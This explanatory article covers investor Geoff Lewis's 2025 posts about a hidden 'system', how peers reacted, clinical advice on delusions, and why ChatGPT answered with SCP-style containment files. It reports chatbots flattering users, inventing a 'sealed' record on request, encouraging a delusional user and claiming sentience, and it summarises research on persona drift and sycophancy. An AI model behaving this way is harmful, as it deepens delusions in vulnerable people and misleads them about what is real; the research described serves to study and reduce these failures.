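# How Tech Figures Reacted to an OpenAI Investor's Apparent ChatGPT-Linked Breakdown

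## What the investor posted in July 2025

In July 2025 Geoff Lewis, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested heavily in OpenAI, posted on X about a hidden "non-governmental system" that he blamed for twelve deaths. He backed the claim with screenshots from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Over the following days, engineers, founders and AI researchers said publicly that they feared he was having a mental health crisis and that the chatbot had played a part in it. Some of them spoke of "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions or psychosis that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Journalists had been describing such cases for months, but the people who built and financed chatbots had said little about them until one appeared to involve an investor in their own industry.

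### Lewis, Bedrock and OpenAI

Lewis comes from Calgary, Canada, and started out as a technology entrepreneur in 2009. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund for several years before launching his own firm, Bedrock, in 2018. Venture capital firms invest outside investors' money in young companies, hoping that a few will grow enough to make up for the rest. Bedrock makes relatively few, large investments. His biography on the firm's website, *Geoff Lewis*, lists OpenAI first among its core investments, ahead of the software companies Rippling and Vercel, the camera company Flock Safety, the weapons maker Mach Industries and Bitcoin. Lewis has also sat on the boards of the ride-hailing company Lyft and the parent company of the Brazilian bank Nubank.

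The size of Bedrock's stake in OpenAI was not public. *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis*, the first of two articles Wilkins wrote about the episode for the technology news site Futurism, quoted Lewis's earlier statements about the investment. Lewis had claimed that Bedrock took part in every OpenAI financing from the spring of 2021 on, starting more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In November 2024 he wrote that he was "delighted to quadruple down" and that OpenAI was now "the largest position" across Bedrock's third and fourth main funds. Wilkins estimated that the two funds together came to hundreds of millions of dollars, but a fund's largest holding can be a fifth of it or nearly all of it, so these figures don't show how much was in OpenAI.

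The firm's size has caused some confusion about Lewis's own wealth. Bedrock says it managed $127 million at first and more than $2 billion by 2025. F4 Fund's *Bedrock*, an outside profile last updated in September 2026, gives a figure of about $3 billion. This money belongs largely to the people and institutions that invest through Bedrock, so it doesn't show how much Lewis owns. *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned*, Wilkins's second article, calls Lewis a "billionaire investor" but gives no figure for his personal fortune.

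Lewis also spoke publicly about AI in the months before the posts. On 1 May 2025 he discussed the economy and AI on CNBC's Squawk Box, according to Bedrock's *News*. The same list includes a Yahoo Finance item from four days earlier whose headline described OpenAI as the company "least vulnerable" to economic headwinds in the private sector.

### The video

Lewis posted the video on 15 July 2025 with the caption "It's time." He called it "a transmission, for the record". He said he had been the primary target of a non-governmental system for eight years and described the system as "not visible, but operational". He said it does not ban or attack people but "inverts signal until the person carrying it looks unstable". As a result, he said, partners hesitate, institutions freeze and the people closest to the target start to wonder whether the target is the problem.

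Lewis saw signs of the system in unanswered email threads, in investors who paused "diligence" (the checks before a deal) and never resumed it, and in quiet remarks that he was brilliant but something felt off. All of these are common in business and usually have ordinary explanations. He also counted anyone who thought he was unwell as further evidence of the system, so it is hard to imagine what could count against his theory.

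Lewis's vocabulary puzzled viewers as much as the story did. Lewis said that the system "suppresses recursion". In mathematics and programming, recursion means a procedure that applies itself to its own results, but Lewis used the word for a trait a person can have, and told viewers that most people don't know what it means. Wilkins recognised the language because families of other heavy ChatGPT users had shown Futurism messages that repeatedly mentioned recursion, mirrors and signals.

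Lewis said that a single individual, whom he did not name in the passages that Futurism published, had started the system with him as its first target. He said it had since harmed more than 7,000 lives through "fund disruption, relationship erosion, opportunity reversal and recursive erasure" and had "extinguished" twelve. He described each of those deaths as preventable and "fully pattern-traced", a phrase he did not explain. The press accounts of the video contain no name, place or document that would let anyone look into any of the twelve deaths. The video drew over three million views within a week, according to *Geoff Lewis SCP Foundation Cyberpsychosis*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture.

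### The screenshots

Two days later, on 17 July, Lewis posted several screenshots of ChatGPT's replies. In the caption, he introduced himself as one of OpenAI's earliest backers and wrote that he had long used GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, in pursuit of truth. He wrote, "Over years, I mapped the Non-Governmental System," and "over months, GPT independently recognized and sealed the pattern." He added that the pattern "now lives at the root of the model".

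By this account, Lewis's theory predates his use of the chatbot. Eight years before July 2025 was 2017, five years before ChatGPT's public release. Wilkins's second article instead reports that Lewis claimed to have uncovered the system using ChatGPT. Lewis's later account cannot establish when he formed the idea, but what he published is better evidence that a chatbot confirmed his story than that it gave him one. That difference matters for almost everything his peers went on to claim.

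One of the prompts Lewis gave ChatGPT is visible in full. In it, he asked ChatGPT to return "the logged containment entry" about a "non-institutional semantic actor", and then to "confirm sealed classification and exclude interpretive pathology". He did not ask whether such an entry existed. ChatGPT produced one, with the number RZ-43.112-KAPPA, a blacked-out access level and an actor called "Mirrorthread", which it classed as a non-physical entity. Another screenshot showed suggestions for "containment measures". Readers soon noticed that all this closely resembled the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project whose horror stories are written as secret reports on "contained" anomalies.

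Lewis invited others to verify the exchanges. Tangermann's *It Doesn't Take Much Conversation*, a third Futurism article from later that month, quotes a post in which Lewis wrote that people need not take GPT's word for it and were "welcome to prompt it" themselves. Futurism's staff did, and had little trouble getting similar containment logs that also mentioned Mirrorthread. This weakens the screenshots as evidence, because if strangers can get the same sort of document by borrowing Lewis's vocabulary, the document reflects that vocabulary.

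Tangermann places the screenshots before the video, but Know Your Meme puts the video first. Know Your Meme's order is more convincing because it dates each post separately, and the first replies about ChatGPT that it records are also from 17 July. However, Lewis may have posted other screenshots earlier.

Lewis defended the video when people worried. He wrote that it "wasn't a collapse" but "clarity", and that those who could not control it had called it "insanity, drugs, or delusion". He claimed to have "receipts", internet slang for proof. In another post, reproduced in The Daily Dot's *I've never seen a mental illness accelerate so rapidly*, he said he had stored them in several places and had no current plans to release them. When Tangermann's article appeared, Lewis had not posted since the day his messages caused alarm.

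### Dates, gaps and what came after

Futurism published its first article on 18 July 2025 and its second, on how technology figures reacted, on 23 July. A version of the story dated October 2026 has the date wrong by more than a year, and no second episode of this kind is known from that autumn.

Lewis did not answer Futurism's requests for comment. No diagnosis of him is public, and a video and some screenshots are not enough to make one. The screenshots also don't show how long he had been using ChatGPT this way, or what came before the passages he shared. Some peers were unsure whether he was serious. Jason Calacanis, an investor who co-hosts the podcast This Week in Startups, said he could not tell whether he was watching performance art or "an episode", and Wilkins also allowed that Lewis might not be serious. The tone of the follow-up posts makes a stunt seem less likely to an outsider,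 but Lewis has never publicly said whether it was one.

Lewis's position at Bedrock appears unchanged. On 18 September 2025, two months after the video, Bedrock (2025) announced the appointment of Michael Liftik as chief legal and governance officer and quoted Lewis, as founder and managing partner, welcoming him. The announcement describes the hire as strengthening the firm's governance and doesn't mention the events of July, so there is no good reason to treat it as a response to them. F4 Fund's profile of September 2026 still lists Lewis at the head of the team. Neither Bedrock's website nor the coverage of the episode includes a later explanation from Lewis of his posts.

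### The terms his peers reached for

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, for example through delusions or hallucinations. A hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, such as a voice. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against clear evidence and that their culture does not share, so ordinary religious beliefs and widely believed local rumours do not count. Someone can have delusions without the other signs of psychosis, and this seems to matter for chatbots. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues analysed reported cases and found clear delusional beliefs, but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought that would point to a longer-lasting illness such as schizophrenia.

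"AI psychosis" is therefore a loose name even for the cases it fits best. Like its synonyms "ChatGPT psychosis" and "chatbot psychosis", it is not a diagnosis. A diagnosis rests on a pattern of symptoms that a clinician can check, with rules about how long they last and which other causes to exclude. "AI psychosis" describes the circumstances in which symptoms appeared. It can cover a person with long-standing schizophrenia whose delusions have come to include a chatbot, or a person who had never been ill before. Both groups seem to exist. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical center where 61% of the cases involved patients in a first episode of psychosis. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) keeps the term in quotation marks.

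The name also implies a cause. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist whose comments Futurism reported, warned that a link between AI and a break with reality does not show that one caused the other. He thinks chatbots tend to be one factor among several, along with sleep loss, drugs and mood episodes, and he called AI "the trigger" but "not the gun". Someone who has seen only a person's posts does not know whether those other factors were present.

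ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text, its training data, to predict what text comes next. Given a prompt, the model calculates which small piece of text is likely to follow, adds it, and repeats the step on the longer text until the reply is complete. It can therefore write what looks like a classified file when no such file exists. A conversation also does not alter the trained model while it is going on, which conflicts with Lewis's idea that his pattern "lives at the root of the model". But ChatGPT can carry notes from a user's earlier chats into later ones, and Max Spero, an AI entrepreneur who commented on the screenshots, suspected that this memory feature was helping to sustain the story. His guess is reasonable, but only someone with access to the full chats could check it.

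Developers also train chatbots further to give useful and agreeable answers, often using people's ratings of the replies. One known side effect is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user rather than tell the truth. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that it admitted was "overly flattering or agreeable". For most users, the result is too much praise for a bad essay, but the harm can be much greater for someone who is losing touch with reality. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* explains that delusions can grow when a chatbot encourages grandiose or paranoid ideas.

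Researchers deliberately provoked the effect in a test described by McGill University. They fed subtle delusions to Google's chatbot Gemini and finally told it that they were going to London's tallest building to share their message with the world. Gemini wished them "profound clarity" at that "elevated point". In Lewis's screenshots, ChatGPT's agreement was drier than praise or good wishes. It supplied a sealed record when he asked for one.

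## Peers who urged help, joked or tried to correct him

Many of the first public reactions were about Lewis himself more than OpenAI or chatbots in general. Some people asked his friends to step in, at least one joked about it, and others tried to explain to him what he had misunderstood about ChatGPT. These three kinds of response differ greatly in how well they follow the advice that clinicians and charities have long published on talking to someone who may have a delusion.

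### Asking friends to step in

Jason Calacanis and his co-host Alex Wilhelm discussed Lewis on the podcast This Week in Startups on 16 July 2025, a day after Lewis posted the video. Ferriss (2022), in *Jason Calacanis on Brooklyn Grit, Big Asks, Angel Investing*, introduced Calacanis as an investor in more than 300 startups over the previous decade, including Uber and Robinhood. The episode, *Thinking Machines’ RECORD seed round, VC Geoff Lewis, and MORE*, was an ordinary business news show. According to its timestamps, the discussion of Lewis began about eight minutes in, and less than seven minutes later the hosts turned to how founders can protect their own mental health.

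Calacanis found the video disturbing and said that "someone needs to get him help", according to Wilkins. Wilhelm said there was "zero shame in getting help" and hoped that, if this was not performance art, the people around Lewis would hug him and take him somewhere he could work it through. Wilkins presents the hosts as having linked the video to ChatGPT, but the remarks he quotes don't mention a chatbot. If Know Your Meme has the dates right, Lewis didn't post the screenshots until the following day, so the video alone had worried the hosts.

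Hish Bouabdallah, a software engineer who has worked at Apple, Coinbase, Lyft and Twitter, asked Lewis's friends and family on X to "please check on him," adding, "He doesn't seem alright." Tangermann quotes a stranger who wrote to Lewis directly, urging him to get help and not to go through it alone.

Clinical guidance supports the impulse to urge help. Mental Health First Aid International's *Psychosis* (2019), a set of guidelines for the public, advises against ignoring warning signs, even unclear ones, or assuming that symptoms will pass on their own. The guidelines draw on the opinions of clinicians, researchers, carers and people with experience of psychosis in 13 countries. This is broad expert opinion, not evidence from a trial comparing ways of talking to someone with psychosis.

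The same guidelines recommend a calm, one-on-one conversation in a safe place. They warn against talking about a person as though they were not there, and against whispering about someone who is paranoid. A public post to a man's friends comes close to doing both. In his video, Lewis had listed "triangulated pings from adjacent contacts asking veiled questions" among the signs of the system, so a friend who called him after reading Bouabdallah's post might have seemed like one of those contacts. But a stranger has few other ways to reach someone's family, and Bouabdallah's post at least left the conversation to people who could talk to Lewis in private.

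### The joke about Kanye West

Travis Fischer, a software engineer who has worked at Amazon and Microsoft, wrote that this was "like Kanye being off his meds but for the tech industry". The rapper Kanye West has spoken publicly about being diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Fischer's comparison implies that Lewis had an illness, was prescribed medication and chose to stop taking it, but no public information supports any of these claims.

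Ye himself had objected to the phrase in February 2022, when a fan predicted that his next album would be great because he was off his medication. Ye replied that it was "cheap and dismissive" to say this whenever he spoke up, The Independent reported.

Wilkins heard in the gallows humour a fear that if a rich investor could lose touch with reality after too many prompts, anyone could. That may be a fair reading of the mood, but Mental Health First Aid International advises people not to laugh at or ridicule someone's delusions, and to tell others to stop if they do. *Should you argue with someone's delusions?*, a guide from the British charity Rethink Mental Illness, explains that negative reactions can damage trust and leave the person isolated.

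Some evidence suggests that stigma also delays treatment. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*, a clinical review, describes a British study of 14 people having a first psychosis, each paired with a relative. Fear, withdrawal and stigma led some families to avoid mental health services. Families matter far more to a patient than a stranger on X does, so the study is only indirect evidence about Fischer's post. But other people worried about their own state of mind could also read his post.

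### Explaining the error to him

Austen Allred, an investor who founded Gauntlet AI, a training programme for engineers, politely corrected Lewis on technical grounds. He wrote that "this level of inference" was not a way to use ChatGPT, and that transformer-based models, which include most large language models, easily start "hallucinating" and find "connections to things that are not real". "Hallucinating" here means producing false statements that sound true, not the clinical symptom. In the longer version that The Daily Dot published, Allred added that the model is still "simply generating the next token", a token being a small piece of text.

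Allred was right to warn about connections. If a user asks a chatbot for the hidden link between two events, it will often supply one even when none exists. His remark about tokens is a weaker argument, because a model produces true answers in the same way.

Jordan Burgess, a software engineer and founder of an AI startup, was both blunter and warmer. He told Lewis that "this isn't as deep as you think it is" and that ChatGPT will write "semi-coherent gibberish" on request. He also assured Lewis that he could "come out of it", advised him to step away and "get more human connection", and asked Lewis's friends to contact him directly. Burgess didn't explain why the gibberish read like horror fiction, but Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, did.

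His advice about company has clinical support. Clinicians at CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, say they talk with patients about their connections to other people, partly because good relationships make life more satisfying and leave less energy for delusions. It is less certain whether stepping away from the chatbot also ends the belief, and the physician Cyril Zakka's comparison with shared delusion depends on whether it does.

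The corrections are harder to defend as a way of helping Lewis, if he was unwell. Mental Health First Aid International advises against reasoning with a person about a delusion, arguing about it or dismissing it. Allred reasoned with Lewis, and Burgess, though kind, dismissed his claims.

### Why argument seldom works

Treatment Advocacy Center's *Communication Tips* (2023) reminds families that delusions are by definition resistant to evidence, but the definition doesn't explain what causes the resistance.

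One explanation is that the belief is useful to the person who holds it. *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* gives the example of someone with dementia who can't find her wallet and decides that somebody has stolen it. She doesn't remember putting it away, so theft explains the loss and brings some short-term relief. A relative who argues that nobody took it is challenging her explanation without finding the wallet. Lewis's story, whatever lay behind it, similarly gave a single cause for unanswered emails and stalled deals. Showing him that the cause was imaginary would have left him with the same problems and no explanation for them.

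Arguing can also make things worse. British Columbia Schizophrenia Society's *Supporting Someone Experiencing Delusions* warns that a debate may bring more distress and more counter-arguments, or lead the person to include their opponent in the delusion. In an account published by the American charity NAMI, a writer who experienced paranoia says their husband and most of their family tried at first to talk them out of it, without success.

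The usual advice is to ask about the belief, show that you have understood, and respond to the feeling behind it, without disputing the belief or agreeing with it. If someone insists that their food is poisoned, Rethink Mental Illness suggests saying, "I can see you're worried. Let's talk to someone who can help." Mental Health First Aid International also recommends looking for a problem the person does recognise, such as anxiety, and suggesting help for that. A friend of Lewis's who followed this advice might have asked how the past eight years had felt, but would not have debated whether Mirrorthread existed.

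Psychiatrists often start in a similar way. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, a study of conversations between doctors and patients, found that psychiatrists most often asked simple questions about the belief without challenging it.

The conversations in that study also suggest that some advice for families is too absolute. Mental Health America's *Will talking about someone's delusions make them sicker?* says that nothing anyone says will convince a person during a psychotic episode. Yet one patient in the study, who had believed that a man was always behind them, told the psychiatrist that they now understood they were wrong. The Colorado clinicians say that "reality testing", or checking a belief against the facts, can help as part of therapy. But therapy gives a patient time to come to trust the person asking the questions, unlike a reply on X.

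Most of this advice was written with human listeners in mind, and a chatbot complicates it. In the screenshots, ChatGPT went along with the belief, which every guide advises against. If friends then refuse to discuss the belief, the person may be left talking about it only with the chatbot. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man, given the pseudonym David, whose friend believed he had found a critical flaw in physics and sent David thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations. They discussed how anyone could know that ChatGPT wasn't lying, but David felt like he was talking to a member of a cult. The article notes that there is no handbook for such conversations.

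Explanations like Allred's may do more good before a person has built much on a chatbot's answers. They may also have helped the many other people who saw Lewis's screenshots and wondered what they were looking at.

### The Goldwater rule

The guidance on delusions applies only if the person has one, and Lewis's peers could not know whether he did. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, an interview on chatbots and mental health, explains that psychiatrists train for years partly to learn to tell a delusion from a fringe belief. Lewis's peers had only a short video and some posts, and Calacanis was not sure Lewis was serious.

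Since 1973, American psychiatrists have had a rule about diagnosing public figures they haven't examined. It followed a survey of psychiatrists about Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, which Fact magazine published during the 1964 presidential campaign. MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026) puts the number surveyed at around 2,000. According to Lesaca's *The Goldwater Rule and the cost of psychiatric silence* (2026), 1,189 of them called Goldwater psychologically unfit without having examined him. Lesaca, a physician, calls the diagnoses "sloppy" and the affair a profound embarrassment for the profession.

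The American Psychiatric Association responded with Section 7.3 of its ethical principles, commonly called the Goldwater rule. Under the rule, which PRMS's *Don’t Forget about the Goldwater Rule* reproduces, a psychiatrist may share expertise about psychiatric issues in general, but may give a professional opinion on a public figure only after examining that person and getting proper authorisation. The rule also covers anyone who has "disclosed information about himself/herself through public media", as Lewis did.

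It binds only the association's members, who numbered 37,000 in 2017, according to Connecticut Public (2017). Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever* reports that the American Medical Association also tells physicians not to diagnose public figures they have not examined, and that the American Psychological Association's president backed the same limit for psychologists. The American Psychoanalytic Association is less strict, letting its members comment on public figures but cautioning them against diagnosing.

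None of these rules applies to podcast hosts or software engineers, and neither does one of the main reasons for them. According to *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016), the psychiatrists' association wants to protect psychiatry's public reputation as scientific and credible, and to keep diagnostic language out of personal and political attacks. Readers are unlikely to mistake Fischer's joke for a medical finding. But laypeople, like psychiatrists commenting from afar, haven't examined the person or obtained his consent, and they know less about what to look for. A wrong guess can still hurt someone whose job depends on investors trusting his judgement.

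The peers differed in how confidently they judged Lewis's condition. Bouabdallah said only that Lewis did not seem alright, and Calacanis and Wilhelm acknowledged that his behavior might be a performance. Max Spero, an AI entrepreneur who suspected that ChatGPT's memory feature was involved, called it "AI-induced psychosis".

### The cost of saying nothing

According to the Free Speech Center's summary, critics of the Goldwater rule think it silences the people best able to judge and leaves the discussion to people without training. The reaction to Lewis partly supports this view, since most of the comments came from engineers and investors. However, the rule lets psychiatrists speak in general terms. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, had already told Futurism, without diagnosing anyone, that people trust chatbots in ways they probably wouldn't trust another person.

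Some psychiatrists go further and argue that they have a duty to warn. In *No Diagnosis Required*, Geddry (2026) traces the idea to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a foreseeable victim from a dangerous patient. The American Psychiatric Association replies that this duty comes from treating someone and does not extend to strangers. The clinicians who disagree are mostly worried about presidents, who control nuclear weapons, and a public diagnosis of Lewis would have protected far fewer people.

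Mental Health First Aid International says that people with psychosis are not usually aggressive, are much more likely to harm themselves than others, and respond better to early treatment. Lewis's peers had some reason to fear for his life, because Futurism had reported on a man whose crisis after heavy chatbot use ended when he charged at police with a knife and they shot him dead.

People can seek help for someone without diagnosing them, though. Mental Health First Aid International tells people who call a mental health service to describe the behaviour that worries them and not to label it "psychosis". Lincolnshire Partnership NHS Foundation Trust's *Talking to someone with Delusions, Unusual Beliefs or Hallucinations* asks carers to contact a support worker or crisis team if they think someone may be suicidal or notice a change in their usual behaviour. Lewis's friends could have done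 the same, and Bouabdallah had asked them only to check on him.

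## Jeremy Howard on why ChatGPT answered like horror fiction

Jordan Burgess had told Lewis that ChatGPT writes semi-coherent gibberish on request, but that doesn't explain why what Lewis received looked like a classified file about an entity in need of containment. Jeremy Howard, a digital fellow at Stanford and a former professor at the University of Queensland, offered an explanation in posts on X that Wilkins quotes. He argued that Lewis had happened on phrases typical of SCP Foundation horror fiction, that ChatGPT continued in the same style, and that its replies then drew Lewis further in. Most of this follows from how language models work, though the part about Lewis himself is guesswork.

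### Predicting the next piece of text

ChatGPT writes its replies one token, or small piece of text, at a time, as Austen Allred had pointed out to Lewis. The probability of each token depends on all the text before it. If x is the user's prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

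The vertical bar means "given". Each token's probability depends on the prompt and any response tokens before it. A chatbot usually picks one of the more likely tokens, but not always the most likely one.

ChatGPT predicts each token of its reply based partly on the prompt, so the prompt's wording affects the whole reply. "Preheat the oven" is likely to lead to a recipe, and "Dearly beloved" to a wedding ceremony. Howard argued that the same happens with any style that is common enough in the training data.

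Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one word in every 100,000 of a model's training data comes from SCP stories, and that a phrase is 1,000 times as common in those stories as elsewhere. Before the phrase appears, the odds that a piece of text is an SCP story are about 1 to 100,000. The phrase raises them to 1 to 100, and a second, equally distinctive phrase raises them to 10 to 1 in favour. A real model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, and phrases in the same sentence are rarely independent clues, but two or three unusual expressions can still make a rare kind of document the most likely one.

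### The SCP wiki and its size

The SCP Foundation began in 2007 with an anonymous post on the message board 4chan about a statue that breaks people's necks when nobody is looking at it. Other writers copied the format, and in 2008 they moved to their own wiki. A typical page gives an object's number, a class for how hard it is to contain, its "Special Containment Procedures" and a description. Contributors write in a flat scientific tone and black out names and places, as if censored. Know Your Meme reproduces an example about a home computer from 1978 that has become sentient and rude. The fictional Foundation keeps it in a double-locked room and forbids staff to plug it into a phone line.

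Howard wrote that the wiki had more than 30 million words, "about 30x bigger than the whole Harry Potter series". The seven novels contain 1,100,086 words, according to Pottermore's *500 million Harry Potter books have now been sold worldwide*, so 30 million words is about 27 times their length. Howard's rounding is fair, since he said "more than" 30 million.

The figure of 30 million words is also about right. *scp-wiki*, a copy of the site posted by a programmer who goes by sandsmark, contains about 20 million words in some 11,400 files, or roughly 1,750 per file. The software catalogue Ecosyste.ms dates the copy's last update to August 2020. A fan-made dataset called *secure contain protect* counts the wiki's pages by year, and its figures imply about 17,600 pages by the middle of 2025. At 1,750 words each, those pages would contain nearly 31 million words. The dataset's median page, at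 10,398 characters, is about as long as the average file in sandsmark's copy.

Sandsmark suggested using the copy for "training some version of GPT" years before Lewis's posts, but that doesn't show that OpenAI used it. OpenAI has not published a full list of ChatGPT's training data, and Howard was inferring that the wiki was included. The inference is fairly safe because the wiki is public, has copies elsewhere on the web, and has a format that ChatGPT imitates easily.

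The comparison with Harry Potter overstates the wiki's share of the training data, though. Developers train large models on trillions of words, and 30 million is only 0.003% of one trillion. The wiki is probably influential because it is so uniform. The dataset credits 3,479 authors, many of whom use the same headings and official voice, which few other texts share. One X user had already guessed in May 2024 that the wiki must have done "something radically weird to the global dataset".

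### Lewis's prompt and the reply

Lewis's request for a "logged containment entry" shows how the matching could have worked. The table compares phrases from his prompt with the wiki's conventions and the corresponding parts of ChatGPT's replies.

| Lewis's words | What SCP files contain | What ChatGPT wrote |
|---|---|---|
| "logged containment entry" | A numbered file with containment procedures | Entry number RZ-43.112-KAPPA and a list of "containment measures" |
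| "sealed classification" | Clearance levels and blacked-out text | A blacked-out access level, marked as sealed |
| "non-institutional semantic actor" | A clinical description of something uncanny | The name "Mirrorthread" and the label "non-physical entity" |
| "triggered" and "protocols" | Accounts of incidents involving the object | An "incident summary" and a "sealed internal containment event" |

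Part of the reply repeats the prompt. ChatGPT reused "non-institutional semantic actor" word for word and answered Lewis's instruction to "confirm sealed classification" with "Sealed Classification Confirmed". Any chatbot that follows instructions might do this without having seen an SCP story. Howard's theory is more useful for explaining what ChatGPT added, such as the entry number, access level and code name.

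Even there, the reply resembles SCP entries more in genre than in wording. SCP objects have numbers such as SCP-079 and classes such as "Euclid", and neither appears in the published parts of the reply. Spy novels and real security reports also have code names and access levels. Howard wrote that Lewis's phrases made ChatGPT produce tokens "from this part of the training distribution", but training adjusts one large set of numbers to fit all the text at once. A reply can therefore draw on several genres together, and the model doesn't open the wiki and copy from it.

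The SCP theory also doesn't fully account for the talk of recursion. Some internet users said recursion was one of the wiki's themes, but Futurism had also seen the word in messages from other heavy ChatGPT users. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI researchers write, suggested that GPT-4o returns to recursion and a few other themes with any user. One of Lewis's screenshots shows that he was using GPT-4o. If the commenter is right, Lewis's prompts elicited the SCP style, but the model already tended to bring up recursion.

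The replies also contradict each other. In one, according to Know Your Meme, ChatGPT wrote that Lewis had "initiated a recursion" and that the actor responsible had received the identity "Mirrorthread". In another, Wilkins reports, ChatGPT described Mirrorthread as an "unbound linguistic process" with no physical form. A real archive would be unlikely to describe the same entry in both ways, but ChatGPT could easily do so if it was making up the file as it went along.

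### How the loop closes

When a user sends a second message, the chatbot's input includes the first prompt, the first reply and the new message, up to a length limit. In the formula, all of this goes to the right of the bar. Even if Lewis had returned to plain English after receiving a containment file, the file would still have been in the input, making another one more likely.

Howard wrote that the tokens ChatGPT produced "triggered Geoff in turn". He did not think this was a coincidence, because the fiction "is meant to be compelling". The wiki's voting system supports him. Readers vote on every page and the community deletes those that score badly, so a model that imitates the surviving pages is imitating stories that readers picked for being gripping. Only 46 of the 19,438 pages in the *secure contain protect* dataset have a rating below zero, and the most dangerous objects tend to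 get the highest ratings.

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) gives some evidence for the chatbot's half of the loop. The researchers adapted Spiral-Bench, in which a model plays an open-minded and suggestible user over 20 turns, starting from themes such as conspiracies, AI consciousness and mania. They had the chatbot write down its assumptions along with each reply. When they left those assumptions in the conversation, later ones grew more strongly, so the chatbot's own words were pushing it further in the same direction, whatever the user added.

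The human half is harder to show in Lewis's case. His one fully visible prompt is already full of jargon, so it probably comes from late in the process, and the exchanges that led to it are not public. Lewis wrote that he had mapped his system "over years" before GPT confirmed it, so he may have brought much of the vocabulary himself. Howard's claim that Lewis "happened across" the right words is plausible, but Howard had seen no more of the chats than anyone else. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows in a mathematical simulation that a false belief can grow through such exchanges even if the user reasons perfectly.

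### Why the reply had no fiction label

Howard explained why the reply looked like an SCP story, but not why ChatGPT presented it as a real record. One likely reason is that SCP stories are also written as if the Foundation existed, and a disclaimer in the middle of a file would spoil the effect. A faithful imitation would therefore leave it out.

Developers give chatbots extra training partly to prevent this. A helpful assistant should respond to Lewis's prompt by saying that no such log exists. But the same training can reward agreement, and Lewis had phrased his request as an order to retrieve something. He had also told ChatGPT to "exclude interpretive pathology". The phrase has no settled meaning, but a chatbot could easily take it as an instruction not to mention mental illness.

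*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies how firmly this training holds. The paper says a newly trained language model can play many characters because it has learned to predict what each might write. Developers then teach it to play one, the helpful AI assistant. The researchers asked where this character sits among the others and how easily a model stops playing it.

The researchers took three models whose inner workings are open to study, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and had them play 275 characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each character, they collected 1,200 answers and averaged the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it writes). They then looked for the main way these averages differed and used it as a scale. In all three models, bards, ghosts and similar figures were towards one end, and reviewers and consultants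 were towards the other. The ordinary assistant was close to the reviewers' end.

Lu and colleagues then altered the activity while the models were writing. Pushing it away from the assistant's end made the models more likely to take on another identity, and pushing harder often made their writing mystical and theatrical. That sounds much like Mirrorthread. But the researchers didn't test ChatGPT, and nobody outside OpenAI could measure what was happening inside it while Lewis was typing.

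An informal test suggests that the rest of Lewis's chat history also mattered. One internet user pasted Lewis's prompt into ChatGPT and reported that it refused at first. After a more polite request, it wrote several paragraphs of SCP-style jargon, but introduced them as a speculative answer in a fictional or science fiction context. Chatbots pick tokens partly at random and OpenAI changes its models often, so one attempt can't settle whether the chat history made the difference.

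### Long conversations and memory

If the conversation history affects a chatbot's answers, the length of the conversation should too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which a LLaMA-2 model talked to a copy of itself and drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds. The researchers who ran the experiment suspected that the opening instructions lose influence as the conversation grows, an explanation that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) also discusses. A paragraph of instructions makes up most of the text at the start of a chat but only a tiny share of it after a hundred messages.

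The subject of the conversation also matters. Lu and colleagues found that coding and other well-defined tasks kept their models close to the assistant character, while emotional disclosures and pressing a model to reflect on its own processes moved them away from it. Lewis's prompt was about "model-archived feedback protocols", so he was asking ChatGPT about itself. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted so far from the assistant character that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers reduced such harmful replies by keeping the model's internal activity within its normal range.

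Records of real chats are valuable because simulated users are a poor substitute for people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 391,562 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers sorted the messages using 28 features. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages presented the chatbot as sentient. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

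The researchers accept that the link could run either way. The chatbots' safeguards may have weakened over time, or people may talk for longer once a chatbot has declared its love. Many of the 19 participants came from a support group for people with such experiences, and others had appeared in widely read news stories, so the percentages describe conversations that went badly and can't show how often that happens.

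Giving different models the same chat history and comparing their next replies is a better test than studying the raw logs, because it keeps the user's side fixed. *DelusionEval* (2026) does this with the chats of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. The researchers cut the transcripts into 677 conversation histories, covering 12,591 turns, and had each model continue from them. They checked the new replies for 16 kinds of behaviour linked to delusions and compared them with the original chatbot's replies.

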